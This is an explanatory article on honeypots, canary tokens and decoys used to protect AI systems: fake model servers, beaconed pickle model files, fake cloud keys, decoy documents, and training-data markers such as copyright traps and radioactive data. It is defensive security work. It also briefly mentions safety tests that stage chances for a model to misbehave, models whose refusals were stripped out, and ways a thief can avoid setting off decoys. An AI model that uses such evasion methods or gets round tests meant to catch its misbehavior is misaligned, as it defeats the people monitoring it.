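# Honeypots for AI systems: fake models, training data and services used to detect attackers

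## What a honeypot is, and which parts of an AI system can be faked

A honeypot is a fake computer system or service with no production use. Its owner places it where an intruder is likely to find it, and either records every contact with it or connects it to an alarm. "Decoy" is a broader term for any planted fake, such as a server, a file, a database record, an access key or even a single answer from a language model. Security teams have used decoys on ordinary computer networks for decades. AI developers own things those networks did not contain, above all trained models that cost a great deal to make but fit in a file, and defenders can fake most of these things too.

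Spitzner (2003), in *Definitions and Value of Honeypots*, defines a honeypot as a resource whose value lies in its unauthorised use. Staff and customers have no reason to use it, so in theory it receives no traffic, and anyone who does connect is likely to be probing or attacking it. An ordinary intrusion detector has to pick hostile traffic out of a much larger legitimate stream. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Spitzner contrasts 10,000 alerts a day from such a system with ten from a honeypot. However, a honeypot detects only activity directed at it, so it misses an intruder who goes straight to the real server.

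How much a contact means also depends on where the honeypot is. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a design for fake AI services, describes scanners that send a few fixed probes to every machine they can reach and rarely return. One such visit means very little on the public internet but is serious on a company's private network.

In AI safety research, "honeypot" also means a test of a model's own behavior rather than a trap for intruders. Researchers stage a tempting chance to misbehave and see whether the model takes it.

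### From Stoll's fake files to honeytokens

In August 1986 an intruder broke into computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer there, and his colleagues decided to watch him instead of shutting him out. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how they attached printers to the incoming lines and, over ten months, saw him try about 450 computers and enter more than 30. He was mainly interested in military machines. They traced his calls to a German city, but he never stayed connected long enough for the telephone technicians to find the individual line.

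So they wrote fake memos for the intruder to find, about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. They added form letters offering more documents by post from a fictitious secretary, and set alarms to go off when anybody opened the files. The intruder spent more than an hour on the files, long enough for the technicians to finish the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the secretary, asking for classified information and a place on the mailing list. Stoll's team concluded that they were watching attempted espionage.

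In *Honeypot, Honeynet, Honeytoken*, a survey of the terminology, Pouget, Dacier and Debar (2003) credit Stoll with bringing the idea into computing. By 2003, honeypots had become a research tool. The best-known group using them was the Honeynet Project, a volunteer organisation. Spitzner started it with other security professionals, according to Gabrys, Silva and Bilinski (2024) in *HoneyGAN Pots*. The project ran whole networks of real machines for attackers to break into. Software inside the operating system recorded what the attackers did, and a gateway let traffic in but restricted what went out, so that they could not easily use the machines to attack anyone else.

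A honeytoken is a fake piece of data, such as a password or an access key, whose use reveals an intruder. Augusto Paes de Barros coined the term in February 2003, when he asked on a mailing list why defenders used only hosts and networks as bait even though accounts and documents would also work. Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded his message to other honeypot researchers. Symantec (2003) published what became the standard example, in which a hospital adds a record for a nonexistent patient, "John F. Kennedy", to its database. No doctor needs the record, so an employee who opens it is probably snooping.

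Two later terms belong here. A canary token is a honeytoken that sends its owner a message when someone opens, loads or uses it. A marker is a unique text or pattern that a data owner plants in a dataset in order to recognise it later in a model that somebody trained on that data. Map-makers did much the same when they drew non-existent towns into their maps to catch copyists. (Research papers often call markers "canaries" as well, which invites confusion.)

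### Four uses of a decoy

Stoll's files did four jobs in one episode. Most later decoys do one or two of them well.

A honeypot can raise an alarm when someone accesses it. A decoy for this purpose can be as simple as one false record or key, and it only has to be realistic enough for an intruder to open or use it. The alarm does not establish motive. Symantec concedes that an employee who opens a bogus research plan may have done so by mistake, so investigators need other evidence of intent.

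They also let the laboratory study the intruder, because what he chose to read showed his interests. Research honeypots are also used to study attackers' tools and methods. The Honeynet Project's machines once captured encoded back-door commands that an attacker had sent over a rarely used network protocol. Spitzner cites this as an example of behaviour that a defender would not have thought to look for.

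The intruder wasted an hour reading, and a honeypot can be built just to cause that kind of delay. A "sticky" honeypot such as LaBrea Tarpit slows automated attacks by accepting a connection and then repeatedly signalling that it has no room to receive data, which keeps the program at the other end waiting. This greatly slows a worm that is scanning a company's network for machines to infect.

Finally, the letter to the secretary showed where the stolen information had gone. Tracing depends on making each fake unique. Symantec's article proposes putting an email with a false login in every senior manager's mailbox, each with a different password. If someone tries one of the passwords, the company knows whose mail the intruder has been reading.

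### Interaction levels

The interaction level of a honeypot is how much of the real service it reproduces. SSH, for example, is the standard program for logging in to the command line of a remote machine. A low-interaction SSH honeypot shows a login prompt, records the names and passwords that visitors try, and rejects every attempt. A medium-interaction one lets visitors into an imitation command line. They can list the files in a made-up directory, create a new file and find it there a minute later, but nothing they type actually runs. A high-interaction one is a real machine with a real SSH server, closely monitored.

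A low-interaction honeypot is easy to set up and fairly safe, but it captures little beyond what its builder expected, and a skilled attacker will eventually recognize it as a honeypot. A high-interaction honeypot can capture anything an attacker does, but that includes attacks on third parties, which its owner must prevent. Gabrys and colleagues match low interaction to reconnaissance and high interaction to later stages of an attack, such as movement from one machine to the next.

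In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built two fake versions of the model server Ollama, one low-interaction and one medium-interaction. The low-interaction version returns a fixed list of models and gives the same reply to every prompt. The medium-interaction version keeps a record of each visitor until they have been idle for 30 minutes, updates the list of models to fit their requests, repeats a phrase when a prompt asks for it and works out simple sums. Neither version contains a language model. A visitor could discover this by fingerprinting, which means probing a service to learn what it is, which version it runs or whether it is fake.

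### What an intruder could find

An intruder from the internet would probably first meet a model server, a program that loads a trained model and answers prompts sent to a network address called an inference endpoint. The most common one in public scans is Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. It also accepts commands to list, delete and download models, and to push a model to an outside registry. A stranger who reaches an unprotected server can use its expensive processors for free and possibly take the model. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, sampled 384 Ollama servers and found that 57% responded to text generation requests and 54% to the push command. They did not try to steal a model, so a response to the push command does not prove that a theft would have succeeded. A fake model server returns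 an invented list of models and well-formed replies, and logs every request.

Many organisations rent their models from a provider and access them with a key, which an attacker can steal. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for using someone else's language model service without permission, through a stolen key or an open server. For this reason, Hammouchi and Lenzini imitate the commercial interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Visitors to these fake interfaces already hold a key, so the operator learns who has it and what they want to do with it. Hammouchi and Lenzini also fake a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI models call outside tools and data sources. An intruder can use those tools through a real MCP server, but the fake one only records each tool call without carrying it out.

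A notebook server, usually Jupyter, lets researchers write and run Python in a browser. Whoever controls one can run programs on that machine and access any data and keys available to it. The fake server in InferD imitates this interface and records guesses at the access token and any code a visitor submits.

Experiment trackers such as MLflow record the settings, scores and output files of each training run. A thief who gets into one can learn how a model was trained and which experiments failed. A fake tracker would hold invented runs with believable scores, and perhaps a pointer to another decoy.

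Data stores hold training sets and the documents that a deployed model uses. A common type, the vector database, stores passages of text as lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. An intruder who can read the database can steal private documents, and one who can write to it may do more harm by planting false passages for the model to repeat. A defender can fake the whole store or add a few fake entries to a real one, as with the Kennedy record.

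The model registry is the catalogue from which an organisation's servers fetch approved versions of its models. A thief can use it to find the models without searching, and an intruder who can change it could substitute a tampered model. The obvious fake is an entry that no production server ever requests, with an attractive name, such as one that suggests an unreleased version.

The last part that can be faked is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights file can alter the model and run it without the developer's fees or monitoring. Elzer and colleagues mention "abliterated" models, whose weights have been modified so that they stop refusing requests. A decoy model is a fake or worthless model file that its owner presents as valuable, and it can contain a canary token.

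All these decoys detect break-ins, but a person can copy a model without breaking in. In model extraction, an attacker opens an ordinary account, sends the model a very large number of questions, and trains a second model on the questions and answers until it responds in much the same way. The attacker never sees the weights and ends up with an approximate copy. Because the attacker enters no server and opens no file, a fake server or file can't detect the copying, and only the model's answers can serve as bait.

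### Why so many AI services lie open

AI services are left exposed partly through carelessness and partly because of how the software is designed. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that developers tend to write AI software for a trusted network and leave the operator to isolate it. Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines, has no login on its control page by design, because its developers assume a firewall surrounds the machines. Ollama's interface has no built-in login either. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how it becomes publicly accessible. A direct installation accepts connections only from the same computer. The official version for Docker, a tool that runs programs in self-contained packages, listens on all of the host's network connections, and tutorials routinely show users how to make a direct installation do the same. Without a firewall, anyone can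 then use it. Hou and colleagues call Ollama public by default, but by this account that is true only of the Docker version.

In April 2025 Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to count 320,102 publicly reachable services from 15 programs. Ollama made up 155,423 of them and Jupyter 24,531, though Jupyter has many uses besides language models. A publicly reachable service may still require a login. When the team sent requests without one to a sample of each program's servers, 80% of the Ollama servers responded, as did 81% of the Llamafile servers, of which there were only 39 in all. No other program tested had a response rate much above 16%, and the Jupyter servers that responded returned their version number but gave no access to files or sessions.

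Xu and colleagues scanned the public IPv4 internet for Ollama daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses over 362 days of observation. That total is close to Hou and colleagues' figure for Ollama, but it includes every address seen during the year. On most days only about 10,500 to 16,800 addresses answered. The median address appeared on five days, and 26.4% appeared on only one. On 25 April 2025, five days after Hou and colleagues' FOFA count, the scan found 16,821 addresses, about a ninth of that count. Part of the gap arises because Hou and colleagues counted services, in one case 6,206 behind two addresses, while Xu and colleagues counted addresses. It is unclear whether this explains the whole gap. The daily scan is the better guide to how many Ollama servers are open at a given moment.

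A fake server would blend in well among this population. Hundreds of addresses appear and disappear every day, many of them in rented cloud space. The most common version of Ollama over the year dated from 2024, and of the servers that lacked a given security fix, at most 2.9% had installed it by the end. A fake that appeared overnight at a cloud address with an old version number would therefore look ordinary. It would also pass the scan by Xu and colleagues, which checked for a valid reply, a list of models and a version number, so their count may well include some honeypots.

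### Where opinions divide

Advocates of decoys argue separately for four kinds: fake models and keys that act as alarms inside an organisation, fake training data that can later identify a thief's model, fake AI services that lure attackers into revealing themselves, and traps in a model's answers that guard against copying the model by querying it. Others think an AI developer should put its effort into other protections first. The factual disagreement is over whether intruders touch decoys at all, and whether decoys still work when the attacker is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out the intrusion itself.

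## The case for fake models and keys as alarms inside an organisation

An organisation can plant fake model files and access keys on its own network to learn of a break-in before the thief steals anything real. Companies can otherwise be slow to notice. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites a Symantec estimate that a company takes 312 days on average to discover a break-in through a previously unknown software flaw.

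The people who argue for these decoys are mostly practitioners, including NVIDIA's AI red team, whose members attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and the companies that make canary tokens. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries*, a blog post from July 2024, accepts that safe file formats and strong access controls come first. But those measures only try to prevent theft, and the red team knew of no alarm designed specifically for AI models. The post recommends canaries because they are quick to make, need almost no maintenance, can sit unnoticed for months and give few false alarms if placed well.

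Haroon Meer, who founded Thinkst, the company behind the free Canarytokens service, makes a similar case in an interview with Krebs on Security (2023). He has little patience for elaborate deception, in which defenders play "spy versus spy" with intruders, because hardly anyone has the time. He argues that most security projects take years, and that a company can put out ten canaries in the meantime. Adoption seems to fit his view. According to *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, most security teams have treated decoys as optional, and cheap, low-effort ones are among the few exceptions.

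### The arithmetic of false alarms

The claim that decoys raise few false alarms matters most. At a hypothetical company where people and programs open files a million times a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of those accesses raises 1,000 false alerts a day, or 365,000 a year. A decoy file that staff open by mistake twice a year raises two false alerts in the same period.

If one real intruder a year sets off both the decoy and the detector, one in three of the decoy's alarms is genuine, compared with about one in 365,000 of the detector's. The detector correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent accesses, but almost all accesses are innocent, so its false alarms still far outnumber the one real alert. A security team can thoroughly investigate three decoy alarms a year.

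The comparison slightly favours the decoy, because the detector monitors every file and a decoy only reveals access to itself. An organisation can cover more ground by planting more decoys, but this also produces more false alarms. If it had 20,000 decoys and staff opened each of them twice a year, it would get about 110 false alarms a day. The advantage therefore depends on putting decoys where staff almost never go.

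Vendors disagree about how often honeytokens raise false alarms. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to Honeytokens* promises none, CounterCraft says there are almost none, and Acalvio's *What is Canary Token?* lists them among the drawbacks. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) is more useful because it describes how Grafana, which makes monitoring software, uses tokens itself. The company says it has planted tens of thousands. Before it told staff about them, a few employees set some off while looking around, and the security team cleared the alarms by asking them what they had been doing. Announcing the tokens reduces such false alarms but may warn a dishonest employee. Grafana also advises against planting many keys in public code repositories, where automated scanners pick up anything that looks like a leaked key.

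### NVIDIA's canary model

NVIDIA's design puts a canary token inside a model file. It takes four steps:

1. An engineer asks Thinkst's server for a new token and attaches a note saying where the file will go. The server returns a hostname (a name such as a website has) that nobody else uses.
2. The engineer adds a little code to a copy of a model file. The code looks up the hostname whenever someone loads the file, and the model otherwise works as before.
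3. The engineer stores the copy where no authorised user needs it. NVIDIA's example has the name "super_secret_model.pkl".
4. A thief downloads the file and loads it. The thief's computer silently asks the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of hostnames, for the address. The query reaches Thinkst, which alerts the engineer.

A DNS query usually travels through intermediate servers, so it can often leave a network that blocks direct connections. For the same reason, the address that Thinkst records may belong to one of those servers rather than to the thief. NVIDIA suggests that the added code could also collect details about the machine it runs on, and that a company could put the same beacon in a real model to track where people use it.

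The post is a proof of concept. Two of the functions in its sample code are empty placeholders, including the one that should insert the beacon. The file it shows before and after the change appears to come from scikit-learn, a library mostly used for models much smaller than language models. NVIDIA does not report any deployment of the technique or any thief caught with it. On its developer forum, NVIDIA only invited readers to suggest other defensive uses.

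### Why the file format matters

The canary model depends on a weakness in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. Most of these instructions create ordinary data such as lists and numbers, but some import a function by name and call it. According to *BC-Breaking Change* from PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, this can be any function. The instructions NVIDIA added import "exec", which runs text as Python code, and a function that decompresses the text first. Attackers exploit the same weakness. PyTorch mentions a ByteDance intern who attacked the company's training runs by hiding code in saved models.

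Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle for model weights, removes that weakness. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file made up of a short plain-text JSON header, which gives the shape of each layer and the format of its numbers, and a block of raw numbers. The loading program reads the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. This protects people who load models, but it also means that a defender can't put a beacon in a safetensors file.

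A pickle decoy would still blend in with many collections of models. *PickleBall* (2025) found that Hugging Face repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions of a model had 1.70 billion downloads a month, and that the number was rising. Owners often keep the pickle file for older software after converting a model. But if a laboratory has banned pickle internally, an intruder might wonder why one pickle file remained.

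Even when a thief takes the file, the beacon can fail. On a machine with no network connection, the code runs but its query cannot leave the machine, and a thief with a valuable model has good reason to open it on such a machine. A careful thief can also inspect the file without loading it. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes a tool called Fickling that lists a pickle file's instructions without running them, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says the site displays the functions each pickle file imports. A call to "exec" would stand out in either list.

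The most common failure may be accidental. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default loaded files in a restricted mode that permits only a limited set of operations. This change does not affect files opened with Python's own pickle loader. A thief who opens a PyTorch canary model in the restricted mode should get an error message, and the defender gets no alert. The thief might then switch the restriction off, as honest users sometimes have to. *DITTO* (2026), a study of scanners for pickle models, notes that restricted loaders often reject harmless models too.

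For safetensors files, the alarm has to be outside the file. Most storage systems can record who opens what, so the defender can set an alert for any access to the decoy. Unlike the beacon, this alert comes when the copying starts, while the intruder is still on the network. But backup programs and virus scanners open every file, so the defender has to exempt their accounts, and an intruder who takes over one of those accounts won't trigger the alert. An intruder with full administrative control may also be able to turn the logging off.

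The defender can also leave a fake access key in a settings file beside the weights. If the thief copies the whole folder and later tries the key, the company that issued it sends the alert, and the thief can't reach that company's logs.

### Designing the fake weights

With an access-log alarm, the contents of the decoy hardly affect detection. An intruder can usually see a file's name and size without opening it, but reading even the header requires opening the file, which sets off the alarm. Better contents are still useful because a pickle beacon works only if the thief thinks the file is worth loading, and because a convincing fake wastes more of the thief's time.

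The file can be made in three obvious ways: random numbers in the right shapes, an older or smaller model under a new name, or a deliberately damaged copy of a trained model. The comparison below is based on arithmetic and how model files work, not on published tests. It uses a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, and an assumed storage price of two cents per gigabyte a month.

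| Decoy | Size and monthly cost | Inspection it survives | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in the right shapes | 140 GB, $2.80 | Name, size and header | Statistics on the numbers, or the first prompt |
| Older model of the same size, renamed | 140 GB, $2.80 | All of the above, loading and ordinary conversation | Comparison with published models, hard test questions, questions about recent events |
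| Small model of 8 billion weights, renamed | 16 GB, $0.32 | Loading and short conversations | Its size and header, if the thief expects a large model |
| Damaged copy of a trained model | 140 GB, $2.80 | Name, size, header and most simple statistics | Garbled answers to prompts |

Random numbers are the safest choice for a fake model's weights because they reveal nothing. A defender can make them more convincing by matching the average and spread of each layer in a real model, but they would still lack the patterns that training leaves across whole layers.

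A renamed model fools people for longest, but the defender has to choose it carefully. If the model is public, the thief can compare its weights with the published file. Some further training would change the weights slightly, but usually not enough to hide their origin. If the defender uses one of the laboratory's own older, unpublished models, the thief still gets a real trade secret.

A thief who takes the damaged copy may blame its garbled answers on a failed download and come back for another, which sets off the alarm again. However, the damage has to be permanent. If the defender only shuffles the layers, the thief may be able to put them back in order and recover a working model. Overwriting several layers with noise is safer, and it is safer still to start from a model whose loss would do the laboratory little harm.

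In all of these designs, a header copied from the laboratory's best model would show a thief how many layers that model has and how wide they are, which competitors would like to know. The defender should therefore copy the shapes from a published model instead. Random numbers under a good name are enough for an alarm alone. A renamed public model is worth the extra work only if the defender also wants to waste the thief's time.

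### Fake keys

Fake keys have a better record in practice than fake models. The usual kind is a key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider of cloud computing. The defender creates a real AWS key that has no permissions and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. The key has to be real because Amazon would reject an invented one without alerting the defender.

In April 2025 one of these keys exposed an intruder at Grafana Labs. The intruder exploited a flaw in one of the automated jobs that the company runs on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and copied some of the passwords and keys available to those jobs. They then ran TruffleHog, a program that searches for keys and checks which of them work. It checks an AWS key by sending Amazon a request to identify the key's owner. One of the keys was a decoy, and the request set off the alarm. Grafana puts some decoy keys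 in locations shared across the organisation and others in a single repository, so the alert also showed where the intruder had got in. Grafana says its staff contained the attack within minutes and that the intruder reached no production systems or customer data.

This is one incident, reported by the affected company, and the intruder did access secrets in five public repositories. But nobody had to fool the intruder, who ran every stolen key through a testing program. The outcome also depended on Grafana having paid for a version of Thinkst's keys that TruffleHog does not recognise. TruffleHog recognises the free version without contacting Amazon.

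A fake key can slow an intruder down even if nobody uses it, because some people who break into networks for a living have become wary of the keys they find. Krebs on Security quotes one of them, Shubham Shah, who wrote that canary tokens have made him very hesitant to use found credentials rather than look for another way in.

An AI laboratory has several natural places for fake keys. Researchers often paste keys into notebooks, so a fake key in an old notebook looks like one left there by mistake. Another can go in the settings of a decoy model in the registry. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* also suggests adding fake entries to the list of MCP servers that an AI assistant can use.

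Fake keys still work as alarms after they leave the network. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the security company Dragos put unique fake keys and web addresses into nearly two million prompts and sent them to AI providers over five months. In the most serious case, somebody stole about two hundred of the AWS keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Dragos had no access to the providers' logs and learned of the theft only because the keys were fake.

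A key also needs believable surroundings. Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, argues that standard decoys are too generic, with usernames like "admin" and addresses at example.com. His program uses an organisation's own names for its services, databases and staff accounts. He compared 32 tokens made this way with 32 made from templates and reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%. No humans took part. The figure comes from a formula that gives more than half its weight to how well a token fits the organisation. One of the three simulated scanners also rewards tokens for mentioning the organisation's own terms, so the program's main advantage comes partly from how the tests are scored. The program also generates AWS key identifiers that are one character longer than Amazon's. The idea is sensible, but a defender would need to put a key issued by Amazon into the generated text and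 test whether people believe it.

### Fake research documents

A thief may want a laboratory's research notes as much as its models, since the notes explain how to build the next model. A single fake memo containing a canary token works as an alarm, just as a fake key does. Another approach hides each real document among many false versions of it. *FORGE* (Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues, 2019) proposed this to make more work for an attacker who has already broken in. FORGE replaces some of a document's technical terms with related ones, so that the text still reads well but is wrong.

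FORGE needs an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field, and few specialised fields have one. Abdibayev and colleagues built a system called WE-FORGE that doesn't need one. It represents each word in a collection of about 10,000 patents as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and sorts the words into 1,000 groups. Any word can replace another in its group. WE-FORGE replaces only nouns, and it keeps those most important to the document because changing them would reveal the fake. It then looks for the set of replacements that changes the meaning least while keeping each fake at least a minimum amount different from the original, and it favours sets in which the fakes also differ from each other.

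To test the fakes, the team showed people 13 versions of a patent, 12 of them fake, and asked for the three most likely to be real. For computer science patents, workers from an online marketplace picked the real one first 23% of the time and computer science graduate students did so 31% of the time, compared with 7.7% for random guessing. The students included the real patent in their three choices about half the time, and took an average of 20 minutes per set.

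These results suggest that fake documents are better at wasting a thief's time than at hiding a secret. The thieves most interested in a laboratory's research can probably find an expert to read it, and the experts in this test did better than the other readers. At 20 minutes a set, an expert could work through 100 sets in about 33 hours and narrow each to three candidates, which would include the real document in roughly half the cases.

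Later systems aim for more convincing text. *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022) blanks out parts of a document and has a model fill them in. Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, choose replacement words that are about as surprising in context as the originals, and report that their fakes are more convincing than those of earlier systems. *Contextual Chart Generation for Cyber Deception* (2024) generates charts to match the text, since mismatched charts would make an intruder suspicious. *HoneyCode* (2021) generates whole software repositories, which could stand in for a laboratory's training code.

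Hiding real documents among fakes also takes more upkeep than planting a few alarms, because staff have to be able to tell which version is real. FORGE puts a hidden code in every version that only an authorised user's key can check, so everyone who works with the documents needs that key. WE-FORGE also calls for each document's author to review the replacements. A laboratory that only wants an alarm can write one false memo, without the keys or reviews.

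### An intruder's path through five decoys

A hypothetical small laboratory has planted five decoys. The first is a fake AWS key in an old notebook. The second is a memo on the shared drive called "Training plan, next model", which contains a canary token. The third is a model registry entry for an unreleased model, "heron-2-preview", which no production server ever requests. The entry points to a storage folder that holds the other two decoys, 140 gigabytes of random weights in safetensors format and a small pickle file with a beacon like NVIDIA's. One night an intruder gets in with a researcher's stolen password.

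| Time | What the intruder does | Which alarm fires |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | Logs in to the notebook server | None, because the password is valid |
| 01:20 | Collects keys from the notebooks and tests them all | The fake key, and the alert names the notebook |
| 01:45 | Searches the shared drive and opens the memo | The memo's token |
| 02:10 | Lists the models in the registry | None, because staff do this every day |
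| 02:12 | Opens the entry for heron-2-preview | The registry's access log |
| 02:15 | Starts copying the folder | The storage system's access log, at the first file |
| 02:34 | Finishes copying, at one gigabit per second | None |
| Next day | Loads the pickle file at home | The beacon, if the computer is online and the loader allows it |

If someone on duty sees the first alert and disables the password by 01:40, the intruder never reaches the memo or the registry. If nobody looks until nine in the morning, the alarms only record the theft. This is why Grafana sends its alerts to the phones of on-call staff.

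A more patient intruder could use the same password without setting off any alarms. They could leave the keys alone, read the production servers' settings to find out which model the laboratory's customers use, and copy only that one.

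## The case for planting fake training data

Fake training data can be planted as a decoy, which is an entirely fake dataset, or as markers mixed into real data. A decoy can raise an alarm while the real assets are still safe, but an intruder who copies only what a laboratory really uses will miss it. That intruder will still copy any markers, though these give evidence only after the theft, and the owner needs some access to the suspect's model to find them.

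### Decoy datasets as alarms

A decoy dataset needs the same access-log alert as a fake file of weights, and it can contain any published text under an attractive new name. The dataset can also include alarms that work after the data has left the network. For example, a defender can invent customer records and give each customer an email address on a domain the laboratory controls. A message to one of those addresses suggests that somebody has used the records. A fake access key in a support conversation works the same way, as it did when Dragos put keys into prompts.

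Image datasets offer a better opportunity because many are lists of web addresses, and anyone training on them has to download the pictures. If a few addresses in a decoy list lead to the defender's server, the thief's download program will contact it. Unlike NVIDIA's canary model, this doesn't depend on an unsafe file format, and the thief can't get the pictures offline. The server records the IP address of the downloading machine, although the thief may be renting that machine.

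Decoy datasets probably raise more false alarms than fake keys, because researchers have good reasons to open an unfamiliar dataset.

### How exposure measures a marker

Exposure is the usual measure of whether a model has learned a marker. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a privacy test, to check whether a model trained on people's emails might reveal them. A data owner can use the same test to look for signs of theft.

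The owner writes a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is", followed by nine random digits, and puts it in the dataset. There are 10^9 possible sentences of this form. To test a model, the owner ranks all of them by how likely the model is to produce each one, with the likeliest first. Then:

exposure = log2(number of possible markers) − log2(rank of the true marker)

The base-2 logarithm of 10^9 is about 29.9. If the true marker ranks first, its exposure is about 29.9, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If it ranks 1,000th, the logarithm of its rank is about 10.0, so its exposure is about 19.9.

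Exposure also shows how likely a result would be by chance. If the model never saw the marker, every rank is equally likely, so the marker would land in the top 1,000 of a billion candidates about once in a million tries. In general, an unseen marker has about a 1 in 2^*e* chance of scoring at least *e*. Half of all unseen markers score above 1, so a score of 1 isn't evidence that the model saw the marker. These odds hold only if the owner chose the marker at random and never published it elsewhere. To persuade anyone else, the owner should also be able to prove they chose it before the suspect trained the model, for example by leaving a sealed copy with a lawyer.

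Ranking a billion sentences is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated the rank by scoring a sample and fitting a curve to the results. In one experiment, they scored all billion sentences. They put "The random number is 281265017" into five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. The inserted number ranked first. The second-ranked number differed by one digit, and the model gave it a probability about 15 times lower.

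Markers are much harder to find in models trained on more data. A translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences fully memorised a marker after four copies. Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, learned from billions of word sequences, and even 10,000 copies of a marker raised its exposure only to 10. An unseen marker would reach that level about once in 1,000 tries. That would be weak evidence for an accusation of theft, but an owner can plant several markers. If three markers each reached 10, the chance of unseen markers producing a combined result this strong would be about one in 4.5 million by Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent tests.

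Researchers still use exposure. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning may be the more relevant case, because someone who steals a specialised dataset will probably use it to fine-tune an existing model instead of building one from scratch. The markers would then be a larger share of what the model learns from.

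### What the owner has to see

To calculate exposure, an owner needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each candidate. Many commercial services return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely words. With these services, the owner can only type the beginning of the marker and see whether the model finishes it. Carlini and colleagues planted a fake social security number, and their model completed it from the first few digits. If a suspect's model produced nine random digits correctly, the match would be very unlikely to be chance, even without a statistical test.

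However, a model can pass this test and still have trained on the data. *Unmasking the Secret Code* uses ranking as well as generated text because ranking can detect slight memorisation that the text doesn't show. The Smart Compose marker was about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative, yet the researchers' methods for extracting secrets did not come close to recovering it. An owner without access to the model's probabilities would have found nothing. A court might order a suspect to provide them, but the owner would probably need other evidence first.

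### Copyright traps

Markers can also help authors find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested this on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, which their partners were training from scratch on three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They generated nonsense passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each into a different public-domain book, between one and 1,000 times. They kept similar passages out of the training data for comparison.

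The best test divided the model's loss on a passage by the loss of another model that was not trained on that passage. Loss is lower when a model predicts the text well. The table gives the results as AUC, the chance that the test rates a passage from the training data as more likely to be in that data than a passage from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
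|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest and most often repeated traps were reasonably detectable. Detection was better for less predictable text, with an AUC of about 0.65 for the most predictable passages and 0.8 for the least. Traps were hard to detect in this model because small models with a lot of training data memorise little. Two methods that look for ordinary passages of a book had reached 0.86 and 0.88 on other models, but only 0.513 and 0.524 on this one.

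An AUC of 0.748 is too low to accuse anyone over a single book, but a publisher can combine results from many books. If the test scores follow a bell curve, averaging them over 25 trapped books would typically give a result that chance produces about once in a million tries. The length of the traps is a practical problem. A thousand copies of a 100-token passage add 100,000 tokens to a book, and the average book in the experiment had 98,000. Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers hide the traps in parts of a web page that readers can't see, and they confirmed that the web crawler Apache Nutch picked up a trap hidden this way.

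Repetition also makes traps easy to remove by accident. Developers routinely delete duplicates from training data. Most compare whole documents, which leaves the traps in place, but a developer who looks for repeated passages will find them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps whose copies differ slightly, so that they survive a search for repeated passages. The paper acknowledges that a determined adversary who knows about the traps could still remove them. A thief has more reason to look for them than a company that scrapes the whole web.

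### Radioactive data

A mark can also be spread thinly across many examples, without repeating anything. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) did this with pictures in *Radioactive data*. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer weighs them to choose a category. For each category, the team picked a secret random pattern of small additions to the features, called a direction. They then changed the pixels of some pictures, too slightly for anyone to notice, to shift the features in that direction.

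A model trained on these pictures learns the pattern along with the category, which tilts its last layer slightly towards the secret direction. To check a suspect model, the owner first uses unmarked pictures to match its features to those of the model that made the marks, because a newly trained model arranges its features differently. The owner then measures the angle between the weights of the suspect model's last layer and the secret direction. If the model never saw marked pictures, the cosine of this angle averages zero, with a variance of 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of features. Since *d* is usually in the hundreds, even a small tilt is suspicious. The owner combines the results for all the categories using Fisher's method.

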